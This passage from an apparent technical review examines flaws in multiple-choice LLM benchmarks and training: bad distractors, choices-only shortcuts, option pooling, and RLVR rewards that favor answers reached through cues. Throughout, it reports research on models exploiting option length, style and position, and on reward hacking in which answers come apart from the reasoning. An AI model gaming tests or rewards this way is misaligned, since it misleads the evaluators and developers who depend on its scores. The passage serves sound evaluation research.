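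| MMLU-Redux | 81% | 13% | 12% |
| MMLU-Pro | 63% | 12% | 15% |

Each of the three revisions did what its creators wanted. GoldenSwag cut the share of items with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of uneven length from 52% to 43%. But the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%, perhaps because a program did the filtering. The share of items with a shortcut didn't fall in any revision, and the small rises could be due to chance.

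For MMLU-Pro, the unchanged 12% is worse news than it looks. With four options, at least two of the three models that test each item would find the key by luck on 16% of items. With ten options, the figure is

3 × (1/10)² × (9/10) + (1/10)³ = 2.8%

So luck could explain all of MMLU's 12%, but only about a quarter of MMLU-Pro's figure. The share of items with a real shortcut may well be higher in MMLU-Pro.

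MMLU-Pro also has more faulty distractors. The share of items with an implausible one rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a second correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and a new distractor is "does not change".

The flawed items in MMLU-Pro seem to come from tripling the number of distractors without making each one more reliable. This could happen even if language models write distractors as well as people do. If 10% of items with three distractors have a second correct answer, and nine distractors fail at the same individual rate, the share of such items rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The same calculation for implausible distractors gives 20%. Both figures are slightly above what the judges found in MMLU-Pro.

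When an item has two correct options, a model that picks between them at random is marked wrong half the time, even though either choice is correct. The rise in such items from 10% to 22% could therefore account for up to 6 of the 16 points that separate MMLU from MMLU-Pro. The exact share is uncertain because the best judge agreed with human annotators on only 82% of the writing labels.

Faulty items can also change which model looks best. When the researchers dropped every item that broke two or more rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third to first among the ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Dropping the same number of items at random moved the two models by only one place each. Dropping the items with shortcuts changed no ranks.

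Models cannot yet fix the items reliably. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B to rewrite a set of TruthfulQA items and gave them a list of each item's flaws. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten items had a new flaw.

### Distractors from a knowledge graph

A more targeted approach starts from known relations between concepts. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates distractors for each item using PrimeKG, a database of about four million relations among diseases, drugs, symptoms, genes and other medical concepts.

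1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the medical concepts in the question and in the correct answer.
2. The program finds each concept in the graph, by exact name if possible and otherwise by similarity of meaning.
3. From each concept in the question, it walks several steps through the graph. At each step it keeps the neighbors whose meaning is closest to the question and correct answer combined, and it avoids the concepts in the answer itself.
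4. DeepSeek-V3 receives the resulting paths and writes distractors that should be misleading but clearly wrong.

The new distractors replace all the old ones, while the question and key stay the same. Yang and colleagues applied this method to six medical benchmarks and compared it with simply asking DeepSeek-V3 for distractors. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks for four of the six models they tested.

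| Model | Original distractors | DeepSeek-V3 alone | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 41.3% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 54.2% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 59.0% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.5% | 64.3% | 61.2% |

Contrary to the averages, the new distractors made the questions easier on MedXpert, the hardest of the six. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 30.0% to 36.8% with the graph and to 45.9% without it. Yang and colleagues suspect that the material is too difficult for the language model to write good distractors. This limits the method, since hard questions are the most useful ones in a benchmark once models have mastered the easy ones.

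Yang and colleagues report no choices-only scores, which would be useful because the options could reveal the answer in two ways. An exam writer wrote the key and DeepSeek-V3 wrote every distractor, so the key could stand out by its style. The program also picks paths by their similarity to the question and its answer, which could produce the convergence cue from the NBME guide, with three distractors that each resemble the key more than they resemble one another.

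They also don't report having doctors check that the new distractors are wrong. The prompt requires wrong options, but a treatment close to the right one in the graph may well be acceptable for some patients. Some of the 10-point drop could therefore come from questions that now have a second correct answer.

### A hundred options

If elimination works because there are so few options, one response is to add many more. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, did this for Korean spelling. The model has to find the one misspelled sentence in a list, so any correctly spelled sentence can serve as a distractor. Lee and Son used only sentences on which three spell checkers agreed.

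They tested 30 misspelled sentences, each 1,000 times at every list length, with newly drawn distractors in a new random order each time. These are the results when the distractors included difficult sentences. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Model | 4 options | 100 options | 100 options, if each distractor is a separate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 67% |
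| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 41% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 8% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.1% |

Lee and Son take the drops as a sign that strong scores with four options can overstate a model's competence. The gap between HyperCLOVA X Think and A.X-4.0 is much larger with 100 options than with four, and their order reverses, so the longer list does add information. But a large drop doesn't mean that the four-option score came from a shortcut.

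Suppose a model picks the misspelled sentence over each distractor with probability q, independently of the others. Its accuracy is then q³ with four options and q⁹⁹ with a hundred, which is the four-option accuracy raised to the power of 33. A model that scores 97.3% with four options would fall to 41% with a hundred, just because it has 33 times as many chances to make a mistake. Every model did better than this rule predicts, probably because some of the 30 errors are much easier to spot than others.

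Long lists also bring back position bias. HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten options 53 percentage points more often than the correct answer appeared among them, and EXAONE did so 31 points more often. Random shuffling keeps this bias from raising their scores, but a low score may partly reflect a model's tendency to choose early options.

Lee and Son added irrelevant text to the prompts to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of options. For the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0, accuracy with 100 options varied by less than 14 points between kinds of padding, and the researchers conclude that length is a secondary problem. For HyperCLOVA X Think, accuracy varied by as much as 47 points even with easy distractors, so its scores on long lists are hard to interpret.

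We would learn little from a choices-only test here, because every item has the same question. A model shown only the hundred sentences can guess that it should look for the misspelled one, and finding it is the skill being tested. Few other subjects offer 99 equally good wrong answers. An exam writer may struggle to find even three good distractors for a legal question.

### Pooling the options of neighboring questions

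The pooled lists of Eltahir and colleagues, which merge the options of several related questions, add options without anyone having to write them. The questions can share a passage, a picture or just a topic, and the model may use each option only once. With N questions and M options in the list, a random assignment gets every question right with probability

(M − N)! / M!

For five questions with four options each, that is 1 in 1,860,480. Guessing all five separately succeeds 1 time in 1,024.

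Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark, but by different amounts. On MMLU-Pro, with three questions and 30 options per group, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%, while Gemma 4 26B fell from 72.5% to 51.8%. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 51.3% to 41.1%. The benchmark's owner can also raise the difficulty later by enlarging the groups. When groups on QuALITY, the reading test, grew from three questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B answered entirely correctly fell from 35% to 9%, although its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%.

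Pooling weakens some cues, because an option that stands out from three others may not stand out from nineteen. But if keys tend to be longer than distractors, they still do in the pool, and the model only has to match the longer options to the questions by topic. That matching is usually easy. On QuALITY, models chose one of the question's own four options 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% for random choices. A model that can tell which four options belong to a question can use the same shortcuts as before.

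Eltahir and colleagues tested a related shortcut by removing the passages, but they didn't hide the questions, so there are no choices-only scores for the pools. On RACE, a set of English reading exams, the average model lost 43% of its accuracy without the passages in the ordinary format and 37% in the pooled one. If the shortcut depended only on having few options, the pooled score should have fallen further, because guessing contributes much less to it. Models that could answer without the passage in the ordinary format could mostly still do so in the pooled one.

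### When the cue turns around

In a pool, the keys of other questions serve as distractors, which suggests a repair. A benchmark could draw all three distractors for every item at random from the keys of other items. All four options would then come from the same population of text, so their wording couldn't favor the right one, and any model that doesn't see the question would score 25% on average.

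Using random keys from other questions as distractors makes the questions too easy, because most of those keys have nothing to do with the question being asked. When Eltahir and colleagues used correct answers from unrelated groups as the wrong options, seven vision models averaged 79.8% on MMMU-Pro, about twice their 39.5% on the original ten-option items. A plausible distractor must relate to the question or the key, and choosing it for that reason makes it different from a random draw.

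Ovcharov ran into this problem when he tried the repair on UA-JudgeExam. He replaced the distractors with correct answers to other items from the same branch of law, matched for length and type of answer, and put the key in a random position. With the question visible, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%, so the items stayed about as hard. But its choices-only accuracy on the 197 test items fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, with an interval of 12.2% to 22.6%. The new distractors had reversed the cue rather than removed it, and Sonnet now tended to prefer a wrong option.

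A score below chance is still information about the answer. If Sonnet's favorite option is right only 16.8% of the time, a model with the same preferences can reject that option and guess among the other three. It will be right with probability

(1 − 0.168) / 3 = 27.7%

which is above the 25% that it would get from blind guessing. Ovcharov calls the new items as exploitable as the old ones, but this calculation doesn't support that. Following the preference earned 13.6 points above chance on the old items, while reversing it is only sure to earn 2.7 points on the new ones. With two options, reversing a score of 16.8% would give 83.2%, but with four, the key may be any of the three remaining options. The gain would be larger if the key were usually Sonnet's last choice, and the published score doesn't show how often it was. A classifier trained on some of the new items would find out.

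The reversal also affects ordinary scores. A model that shares Sonnet's preferences is biased toward the wrong option whenever it is unsure, while a model with different preferences isn't. So some of the 4.6-point fall with the question visible may come from sharing Sonnet's preferences in legal phrasing.

Ovcharov tried other ways of choosing the replacement answers. When he chose those most similar to the question, the three distractors resembled each other, which made the key the odd one out. When he chose those most similar to the key, he got the opposite pattern. He found no rule that brought the score to chance.

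He also had Sonnet write new distractors and a second model confirm that each was wrong. On 113 items, Sonnet's choices-only accuracy was 38.1% with the new distractors and 27.4% on the human-written originals. Sonnet may have detected its own writing, but with so few items the difference could be chance. Yang and colleagues' results show no such advantage when the question is visible. DeepSeek-V3 lost 10.1 points on the graph-based distractors it had written itself, and the other five models lost 10.4 to 11.6. Avoiding distractors written by a model under test is still an easy precaution.

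Sharing options between questions can guarantee chance-level accuracy for a model that sees only the options, without making the distractors irrelevant. Balepur and Rudinger's contrast set used the same two options for two questions with different answers. A benchmark maker could extend this to four related questions by using their four keys as the options for each, as long as each key is wrong for the other three questions. A model that sees only the options, and always gives the same answer to the same set, then gets exactly one of the four right, whatever cues the wording contains. A model that has memorized the questions could still answer them. It is hard to find enough groups of four questions that are closely related but have no answer in common.

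### Checking new distractors

*EgoTools* (Tian, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough set of checks for a benchmark of 1,000 questions about first-person videos of people using tools. People wrote 900 questions, and a program generated the other 100 from 3D data. Because the number of distractors varied, Tian and colleagues brought every item to eight options. They added distractors to items with fewer than seven, checked those with exactly seven, and cut longer lists to the seven most plausible.

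A program then looks for problems in each item, such as

- options like "all of the above"
- two options that are nearly identical, or one that contains another
- a distractor that only rearranges the words of the key
- a key that shares too many words with the question

It also checks whether the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions and whether they are systematically longer or shorter than the distractors. Items that fail either go back for new distractors or go to a person.

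The length check compares the key with its seven distractors. If L is the length of the key in characters, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distractors' lengths, the program calculates

z = (L − μ) / σ

and flags the item if z is above 1.5 or below −1.5. With distractors that average 40 characters and have a standard deviation of 8, a key of 56 characters has a z of 2 and fails, while one of 50 characters passes. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the average z was +2.21, so picking a long option would have been an excellent strategy. After the repairs it was −0.15.

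This check misses two shortcuts. First, a key can be the longest option and still pass, since the longest of seven distractors is typically only about 1.35 standard deviations above their mean. An auditor should therefore also check that the key is the longest option in about one question in eight. Second, the limit applies only to keys, so a model that learned the rule could reject any option whose length is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the other seven. Applying the same limit to every option would fix this.

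Options of equal length can still differ in style if different people or models wrote them. This can happen with the items Tian and colleagues revised, because they replaced the distractors but kept the original correct answer where possible. It is safer to have one writer or model rephrase all of an item's options together, without knowing which is correct. The Story Cloze endings showed that using a single author isn't enough if that author knows the correct answer. Someone then has to check that the rephrasing hasn't changed which option is correct.

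To look for second correct answers, Tian and colleagues gave 250 of the questions to annotators who hadn't written them and couldn't see the key. Each question received two independent answers, and 89.8% of these matched the key. The annotators flagged 14 questions (5.6%) as ambiguous or as having several plausible answers, and the team reviewed all 14 and fixed those that failed the review. If the other 750 questions are similar, about 40 have the same problem. For a larger benchmark, models can do the first check. Eltahir and colleagues showed three models each question with its key and asked whether any other option was also correct. They flagged the question if two of the three models named one.

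Even with all these checks, EgoTools has a large shortcut. Without the video, Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 42.7%, which is more than four-fifths of its 51.7% score with the video and well above the 12.5% expected by chance. Common sense about tools may explain much of the score without video, since the model could still read the questions. Tian and colleagues cite the 9-point difference as proof that the video matters, and they acknowledge that some items still contain usable cues. They don't report a choices-only run, which would show how much of the score comes from the options.

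That run should come last, because any later edit can create a new cue. It needs several models that neither wrote nor selected the distractors, including one stronger than those that did, and ideally a classifier trained on part of the new items. With 1,000 eight-option items in random order, a score outside roughly 10.5% to 14.5% would be a reason to look again. This includes scores below the range, which may mean that the new distractors have only reversed the old cue.

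## Training on multiple-choice questions without rewarding the shortcut

Developers also train models on multiple-choice questions, because a program can check an answer by comparing two letters. A shortcut can do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where it only inflates a score. Rewarding an answer reached through a cue makes the model more likely to use the cue again.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and picks an option, and it gets a reward of 1 if that option is the key and 0 if it isn't. Nothing checks the reasoning. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer each item several times and gives each answer an advantage

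A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the answer's own reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If a model can't solve a four-option item and guesses at random eight times, it has a 90% chance, 1 − (3/4)⁸, of getting at least one right. If exactly one guess is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.6. On an easy item with seven right answers out of eight, each right answer gets 0.4. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, and Schumann and Riezler (2025) found in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* that these successes are also the most likely to come from wrong reasoning.

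### Spurious rewards

In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Xu Guo, Qiming Ge and colleagues call a reward spurious when the model picks the key after flawed reasoning. They model the chance of this as

Pr(key | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining term, s, is the chance that a model with flawed reasoning picks the key when it isn't guessing, for example because the distractors are too weak to attract it. Multiplying the result by the share of answers with flawed reasoning gives the rate of spurious rewards.

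For example, suppose half of a model's answers have flawed reasoning, with λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6. With four options, 21% of all answers earn a spurious reward. Using ten options lowers this to 18% if s stays the same. Keeping four options but using stronger distractors that reduce s to 0.2 lowers it to 11%.

Guessing and cues also affect training differently. A random guess is right equally often whatever reasoning came before it, so it mostly adds noise. But if the longest option is correct in 60% of the items that a model can't solve, picking it is rewarded more often than guessing, and training will reinforce that habit. The formula doesn't separate such cues from partial knowledge, because s covers both.

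### How many options a training item needs

Xu Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option items from MMLU-Pro and set aside 1,413 of them for testing. They randomly deleted distractors to make versions with two, four, six and eight options, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on each version, and tested every trained model on all five versions, including the original. The table shows accuracy on the shortest and longest versions.

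| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 67.7% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Llama did best on each of the five tests after training on questions with the same number of options as the test. Qwen2 did so on three tests, and on the other two it did best after training on the next number up or down. Many of the differences are about a point and could be chance. The difference between training on two options and training on ten is clearer, at 6.2 points for Llama on the ten-option test and 8.9 points for Qwen2 on the two-option test.

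Part of the mismatch comes from a position bias that the models learned in training. After training on two-option items, both models picked A and B too often on ten-option items, although the correct answers were spread evenly over the ten letters. When trained on ten-option items, they chose the letters almost equally often. Labeling the two training options with random letters from A to J would show how much of the mismatch comes from this bias.

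The problem also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, where training on two-option questions raised the two-option score by 4.3 points but the ten-option score by only 0.3. A developer who doesn't know how many options the questions will have can train on a mix of the versions. For both small models, this gave an average score within half a point of the best single version's.

Adding distractors back also helped. When each model wrote eight new distractors for its two-option training items, Llama's ten-option score rose to 56.1% and Qwen2's to 50.7%. That recovered 60% of Llama's loss and all of Qwen2's. Distractors from much stronger models worked no better.

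### Which distractor to keep

The next experiment cut every training item to the key and one distractor, and varied which distractor stayed. A model answered each ten-option item eight times, and a distractor's strength was the share of the model's wrong answers that went to it. Eight answers can't cover nine distractors, so the weakest distractor was always one the model had never picked.

| Distractor kept | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
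|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |

Keeping the weakest distractor lowered scores by 3.1 and 6.8 points compared with keeping a random one. Keeping the strongest raised them by less than a point, which could be chance. This result may understate the benefit, because when a model gets all eight answers right, every distractor ties at zero and the choice of the "strongest" is arbitrary.

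Xu Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to weak distractors that models can reject without sound reasoning. Models trained with the weakest distractors soon got many items right on every try, and they wrote shorter answers. But easy distractors would slow learning even if the model never used a shortcut, because when all eight of the model's answers to an item are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that item. This is a simpler explanation for at least some of the loss.

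### Replacing the weak distractors

Their repair, Iterative Distractor Curation, writes new distractors for training and keeps the stem and key.

1. The model in training answers the item several times, and the program discards the distractors it never picks.
2. A second model writes replacements. The program keeps those that attract at least one wrong answer and don't mean the same as the key.
3. Once every slot has a distractor that works, the second model writes a rival to the weakest one. The rival takes its place if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
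4. After seven rounds, the program picks the version with the most working distractors, and among equals the one with the lowest accuracy.

Xu Guo and colleagues applied this to about 10,000 four-option items from MedQA. They compared it with training on the original items and with three ways of converting the items to free response. The scores are averages over five medical tests.

| Training | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
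|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original items | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable items left out | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Items reworded as open questions | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Replaced distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are relative to the untrained models. The gains are 1.73 and 2.45 points over training on the original items, which is the relevant comparison for someone choosing distractors.

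A check with three training runs doesn't settle whether these smaller gains are reliable, because it seems to use the wrong baseline. The scores it lists for training on the original items, 39.33% and 48.59%, are almost exactly the untrained models' scores in the table above. Scores after training with the replaced distractors varied by only about a quarter of a point between runs, so the gains are probably not luck. On a test of law questions, Qwen2.5 14B also scored 2.7 points higher after training with the new distractors than with the original items, but the test had only about 100 questions, so the gain amounts to about three of them.

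The method takes little time, since the replacement took an hour and a half and the training 18 to 20 hours. The model being trained can also write its own distractors. With this approach, Qwen2 scored 42.39% on average and Llama 52.49%.

Replacing distractors lowered the rate of spurious rewards from 0.260 to 0.110, according to judgments by DeepSeek-V3.1 that people then verified. On MMLU-Pro, increasing the number of options from two to ten lowered the rate from 0.241 to 0.095. With 200 and 400 annotated pairs of answers, both drops are too large to be chance. Fewer rewards went to flawed reasoning, but that will happen whenever flawed reasoning leads to the correct option less often, so it doesn't show that the trained model relies less on cues in the options.

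In the work by Xu Guo and colleagues, too, people wrote the keys and a language model wrote the new distractors, so training could reward a model for telling the two apart. They didn't run a choices-only test to check for this. Selecting distractors that fool the model before training doesn't rule it out, because the model may learn to recognize their style during training.

The check for second correct answers is also narrow. It is instructed to reject only options completely identical in meaning to the key, such as "Vitamin B1" for thiamine, and it found at least one in 222 of 5,000 sampled items. A different treatment that is also acceptable would pass, and training would then penalize a correct answer. Choosing distractors by how well they attract a model makes second correct answers more likely, as it does in benchmarks.

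### Discounting luck and filtering the training items

Schumann and Riezler keep the options but give less weight to successes that may be luck. They estimate the probability that the model's true success rate on an item is above chance, and multiply the advantages by it. If a model gets h of G tries right, this probability is

P(μ > 1/k), where μ follows a Beta(1 + h, 1 + G − h) distribution

and k is the number of options. With five options and 32 tries, 2 right answers give a weight of about 0.03, and 12 give 0.99.

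They trained Llama 3 1B on AQuA, a set of five-option math problems. With the weights, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from 63.7% to 65.0% on AQuA and from 46.3% to 50.0% on another math test, while accuracy hardly changed. This method reduces the influence of lucky guesses, but it can't detect a cue in the options. If the longest option is right, a model that always picks the longest succeeds on every try, so the item gets nearly full weight.

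Other developers change the reward or the items. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) adds penalties when a model answers a medical question before doing any detailed reasoning. A model can still pick an option by its wording and write the expected reasoning before stating its answer.

*OmniReasoner* (2026) describes a filter for training items about videos. A model that can't see the video tries each question with its options, and the developers discard the items it solves with high confidence. Like other item filtering, this will miss cues that the filtering model can't use. The item-writing instructions also say that the correct option must be neither the longest nor the shortest. If every item obeyed this, a model could reject the longest and shortest of the four options and guess right half the time. The options must also be within 10% to 15% of each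 other in length, which makes the pattern hard to notice, but RLVR could still reward a model for finding it.

### Dropping the options

A more drastic solution is to stop training on multiple choice. According to Xu Guo and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discard such questions or convert them to free response. Discarding them prevents the shortcut but loses whatever the model could have learned from them. Converting them keeps the questions and makes a correct guess very unlikely, since the model no longer has a short list of options to choose from or narrow down.

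Some multiple-choice questions can't be converted to open-ended ones. *Med-R³* (2025) converts a medical question only if it still makes sense without its options and has a single best answer that isn't a range or a vague value. It excludes questions that ask for the "least likely" option. A question bank full of "which of the following" questions would lose many items under these rules.

Grading is harder too. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that rules can't check most answers in fields such as law and healthcare, so developers usually use another language model to grade them. If that model accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, the rewards are again unreliable.

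In the medical comparison above, training on converted items was no better than training on the original items for Qwen2 and 1.0 to 1.5 points better for Llama. These results probably understate the value of conversion, because four of the five tests were multiple choice and training on the original items gave the models practice in that format.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) converted 20,000 multiple-choice questions about images into open questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL models on them. These models matched the multiple-choice scores of models trained on the original format and scored about six points higher on open questions. According to the project page, training on the original items raised multiple-choice scores but lowered scores on open questions. This is good evidence that multiple-choice training can teach something that doesn't carry over to answering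 freely. It could be a cue in the options, elimination, or practice with lists of options, and only a test that shows the options without the question would distinguish the first from the other two.

Some developers instead convert open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. For tasks without a single right answer, *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) has the model choose between a better and a worse response, shown in random order. The model therefore can't use position to find the better response, but a guess still earns a reward half the time. If the better responses are usually longer, the model can also use length as a cue.

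### Shuffling during training

Training on items with unevenly placed keys can teach a model a position bias it didn't have before. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested the extreme case. They turned grade-school math problems into four-option items and trained models with GRPO, once with the options shuffled and once with the key always at A. Every reward was correct in both cases.

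On new items with shuffled options, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored about 67% after training with shuffled options and 26% after training without shuffling, when it picked A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 82% and 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems even without shuffling in training, so the effect varies a lot between models.

The models may still have been able to do the math. In one case, Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, then chose A, which was 3. A language-model judge found that 66% of that model's answers had reasoning that supported the right answer but a wrong final choice. A stricter check, which looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, found this in 19%.

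Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps on shuffled items. Some recovered, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still picked A about 84% of the time on 50 MMLU questions. Developers should therefore shuffle before training starts. Few real datasets are as lopsided as the one that biased these models, and a model trained on a mildly uneven question bank like UA-JudgeExam would presumably learn a much weaker bias.

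Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can have a similar effect. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025), fine-tuning raised Llama 3.2 Vision's score on a visual benchmark from 39.6% to 50.2% with the options in their original order, but only from 39.8% to 40.2% with the options shuffled.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, build option shuffling into the reward. The model reasons and answers, then sees the options in a new order and answers again from the same reasoning. It gets the full reward only if it picks the correct answer both times. On MMVU, a video benchmark, the model gave the same answer before and after the shuffle on 74.6% of items, compared with 49.8% under ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on three video benchmarks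 rose by 2.2 points.

Many of the inconsistent answers probably came from reasoning that ended with a letter, such as "thus the answer is (C)", which referred to a different option after the shuffle. The reward discourages such reasoning, but it doesn't discourage choosing an option by its length or style, because shuffling doesn't change either.

### Training on missing and mismatched questions

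The most direct approach is to teach a model that options without their question have no right answer. Shah, Gupta and Roth did this with RoBERTa in *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?* (2020), years before RLVR. Their model scored each option separately, using the question and a supporting text. During training, they often blanked out the question, the option or the text, or replaced it with one that didn't belong, and marked the combination as wrong. They also trained the model to judge each option as right or wrong instead of picking the best of the set.

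| Dataset | Complete items, before | Complete items, after | No question, before | No question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.8% | 12.4% |
| ARISTO | 78.3% | 75.8% | 55.3% | 35.4% |
| QASC | 85.2% | 82.6% | 34.3% | 12.3% |

Judging options one by one had little effect by itself (no-question scores were 60.0%, 51.8% and 39.2%), so the altered examples caused most of the drop. On QASC, which has eight options, the model ended up at chance. On RACE, which has four, it scored about half of chance, so its choices were still related to the answer, but it picked the correct option less often than random guessing would.

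These results come closest to showing that a change in training lowers choices-only accuracy, although the model could still see the supporting text. But the test used the same blank question as the training, so the model may have learned to reject every option when the question is blank and may still use cues in the options when a question is present. Testing it on a contrast set, where the same options have different correct answers depending on the question, would show whether it still relies on those cues.

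An RLVR version could include a "can't tell" option and reward the model for choosing it when the question is missing or belongs to another item. Mismatched questions would be more useful than blank ones, since the model has to read a question to notice that it doesn't fit the options.

There is almost no evidence either way for the newer methods. Balepur and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. Both versions beat chance on every dataset when given only the options, and GRPO's accuracy was not much higher. Chandak and colleagues showed that a model can learn such cues when it trains without the questions, but that is a different task from ordinary RLVR.

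Comparing choices-only accuracy before and after training would help, but a rise wouldn't prove that training taught a shortcut, because a model that learns more medicine can also reject more false options. A better experiment would train one copy of a model on multiple-choice items and another on the same items in free-response form, then test both copies on new items with the questions removed and only the options shown. If both copies learned about the same amount of medicine, a higher score for the first would suggest that the multiple-choice format taught it to use the options.

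## Withholding the options to see what shortcut remains

A repaired multiple-choice item still shows the model the correct answer among its options. Shuffling moves that answer, filtering leaves the remaining items unchanged, and new distractors replace only the wrong options. An auditor can find out how much a score still depends on the options by hiding them while the model works on the question.

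### Ways to hide the options

| Design | What the model sees while it reasons | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | Question and options | Picks an option |
| Free response | Question only | Writes its own answer |
| Options afterwards | Question only | Sees the options at the end and picks one |
| Options midway | Question only at first, then both | Picks an option |

In free response, the model can't eliminate options, work backwards from them or pick the odd one out. But it also loses the chance of a lucky guess and any hint about how precise the answer should be, and a program can no longer grade the answer by comparing letters. Showing the options after the model has reasoned keeps the simple grading and prevents the options from guiding the reasoning, although the model can still choose by their wording once it sees them. Showing them midway is mainly useful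 for agents that work in many steps, because it can reveal when the options start to help.

Free-response accuracy is a useful baseline for judging new distractors because it depends only on the question and the key. Suppose a model scores 60% without options, 88% with the old distractors and 76% with the new ones. The new distractors cut the advantage of seeing the options from 28 points to 16. After filtering items, the auditor has to recalculate the free-response score on the remaining ones, since they tend to be harder.

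### Options before or after the reasoning

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown compared these formats on 27 models and 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (ICML 2026). Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered without options, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.3% without options, which left room for a gain of at most 22.7 points.

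Some of this gap is luck, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess an option. For four options, the paper adjusts the free-response score to

0.75 × score + 0.25

which is what the model would get if it guessed at random on every question it had answered wrongly. Suppose it scores 90% with options and 55% without. The adjusted score is 66%, so guessing explains 11 of the 35 points, or about a third. Nearly every model in the study did better with options than its adjusted score.

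The remaining two-thirds need another explanation. Without options, this model gets 45 of every 100 questions wrong. To reach 90% with options, it has to pick the key on 35 of those 45, or 78%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even a model that could reject each distractor half the time would pick the key on only 47% of those questions. Either the options help a great deal, or the free-response score is too low.

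The measured free-answer accuracy may well be somewhat too low. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with rules that compare numbers after rounding and formulas by algebra, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. They removed questions with phrases such as "which of the following" and questions whose reference answers the grader couldn't process, but neither filter checks whether a question has only one good answer.

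Another possible explanation is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the closest option. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The share was much higher for some other models, at 82% and 86% for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

Chandak and colleagues give an example in which this habit led to a wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B had to find the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands reversibly at constant temperature. It calculated 2.88 J/K, the change for the gas alone, and chose 3.2 J/K as the nearest option. The correct answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Someone who saw only the choice of 3.2 might suspect an arithmetic slip, when the model had left out the surroundings. According to the ICML summary of the work by Raman and colleagues,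 the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of its mistake. The nitrogen question also has a textual cue, since the correct answer is the only option without a unit.

### Stopping the model from thinking again

If a model sees the options after it has reasoned, it may start reasoning again. Raman and colleagues therefore made the models without built-in reasoning reply with a single letter once they saw the options. Most reasoning models can't answer this way, but the Qwen3 models can switch off their reasoning for the second step.

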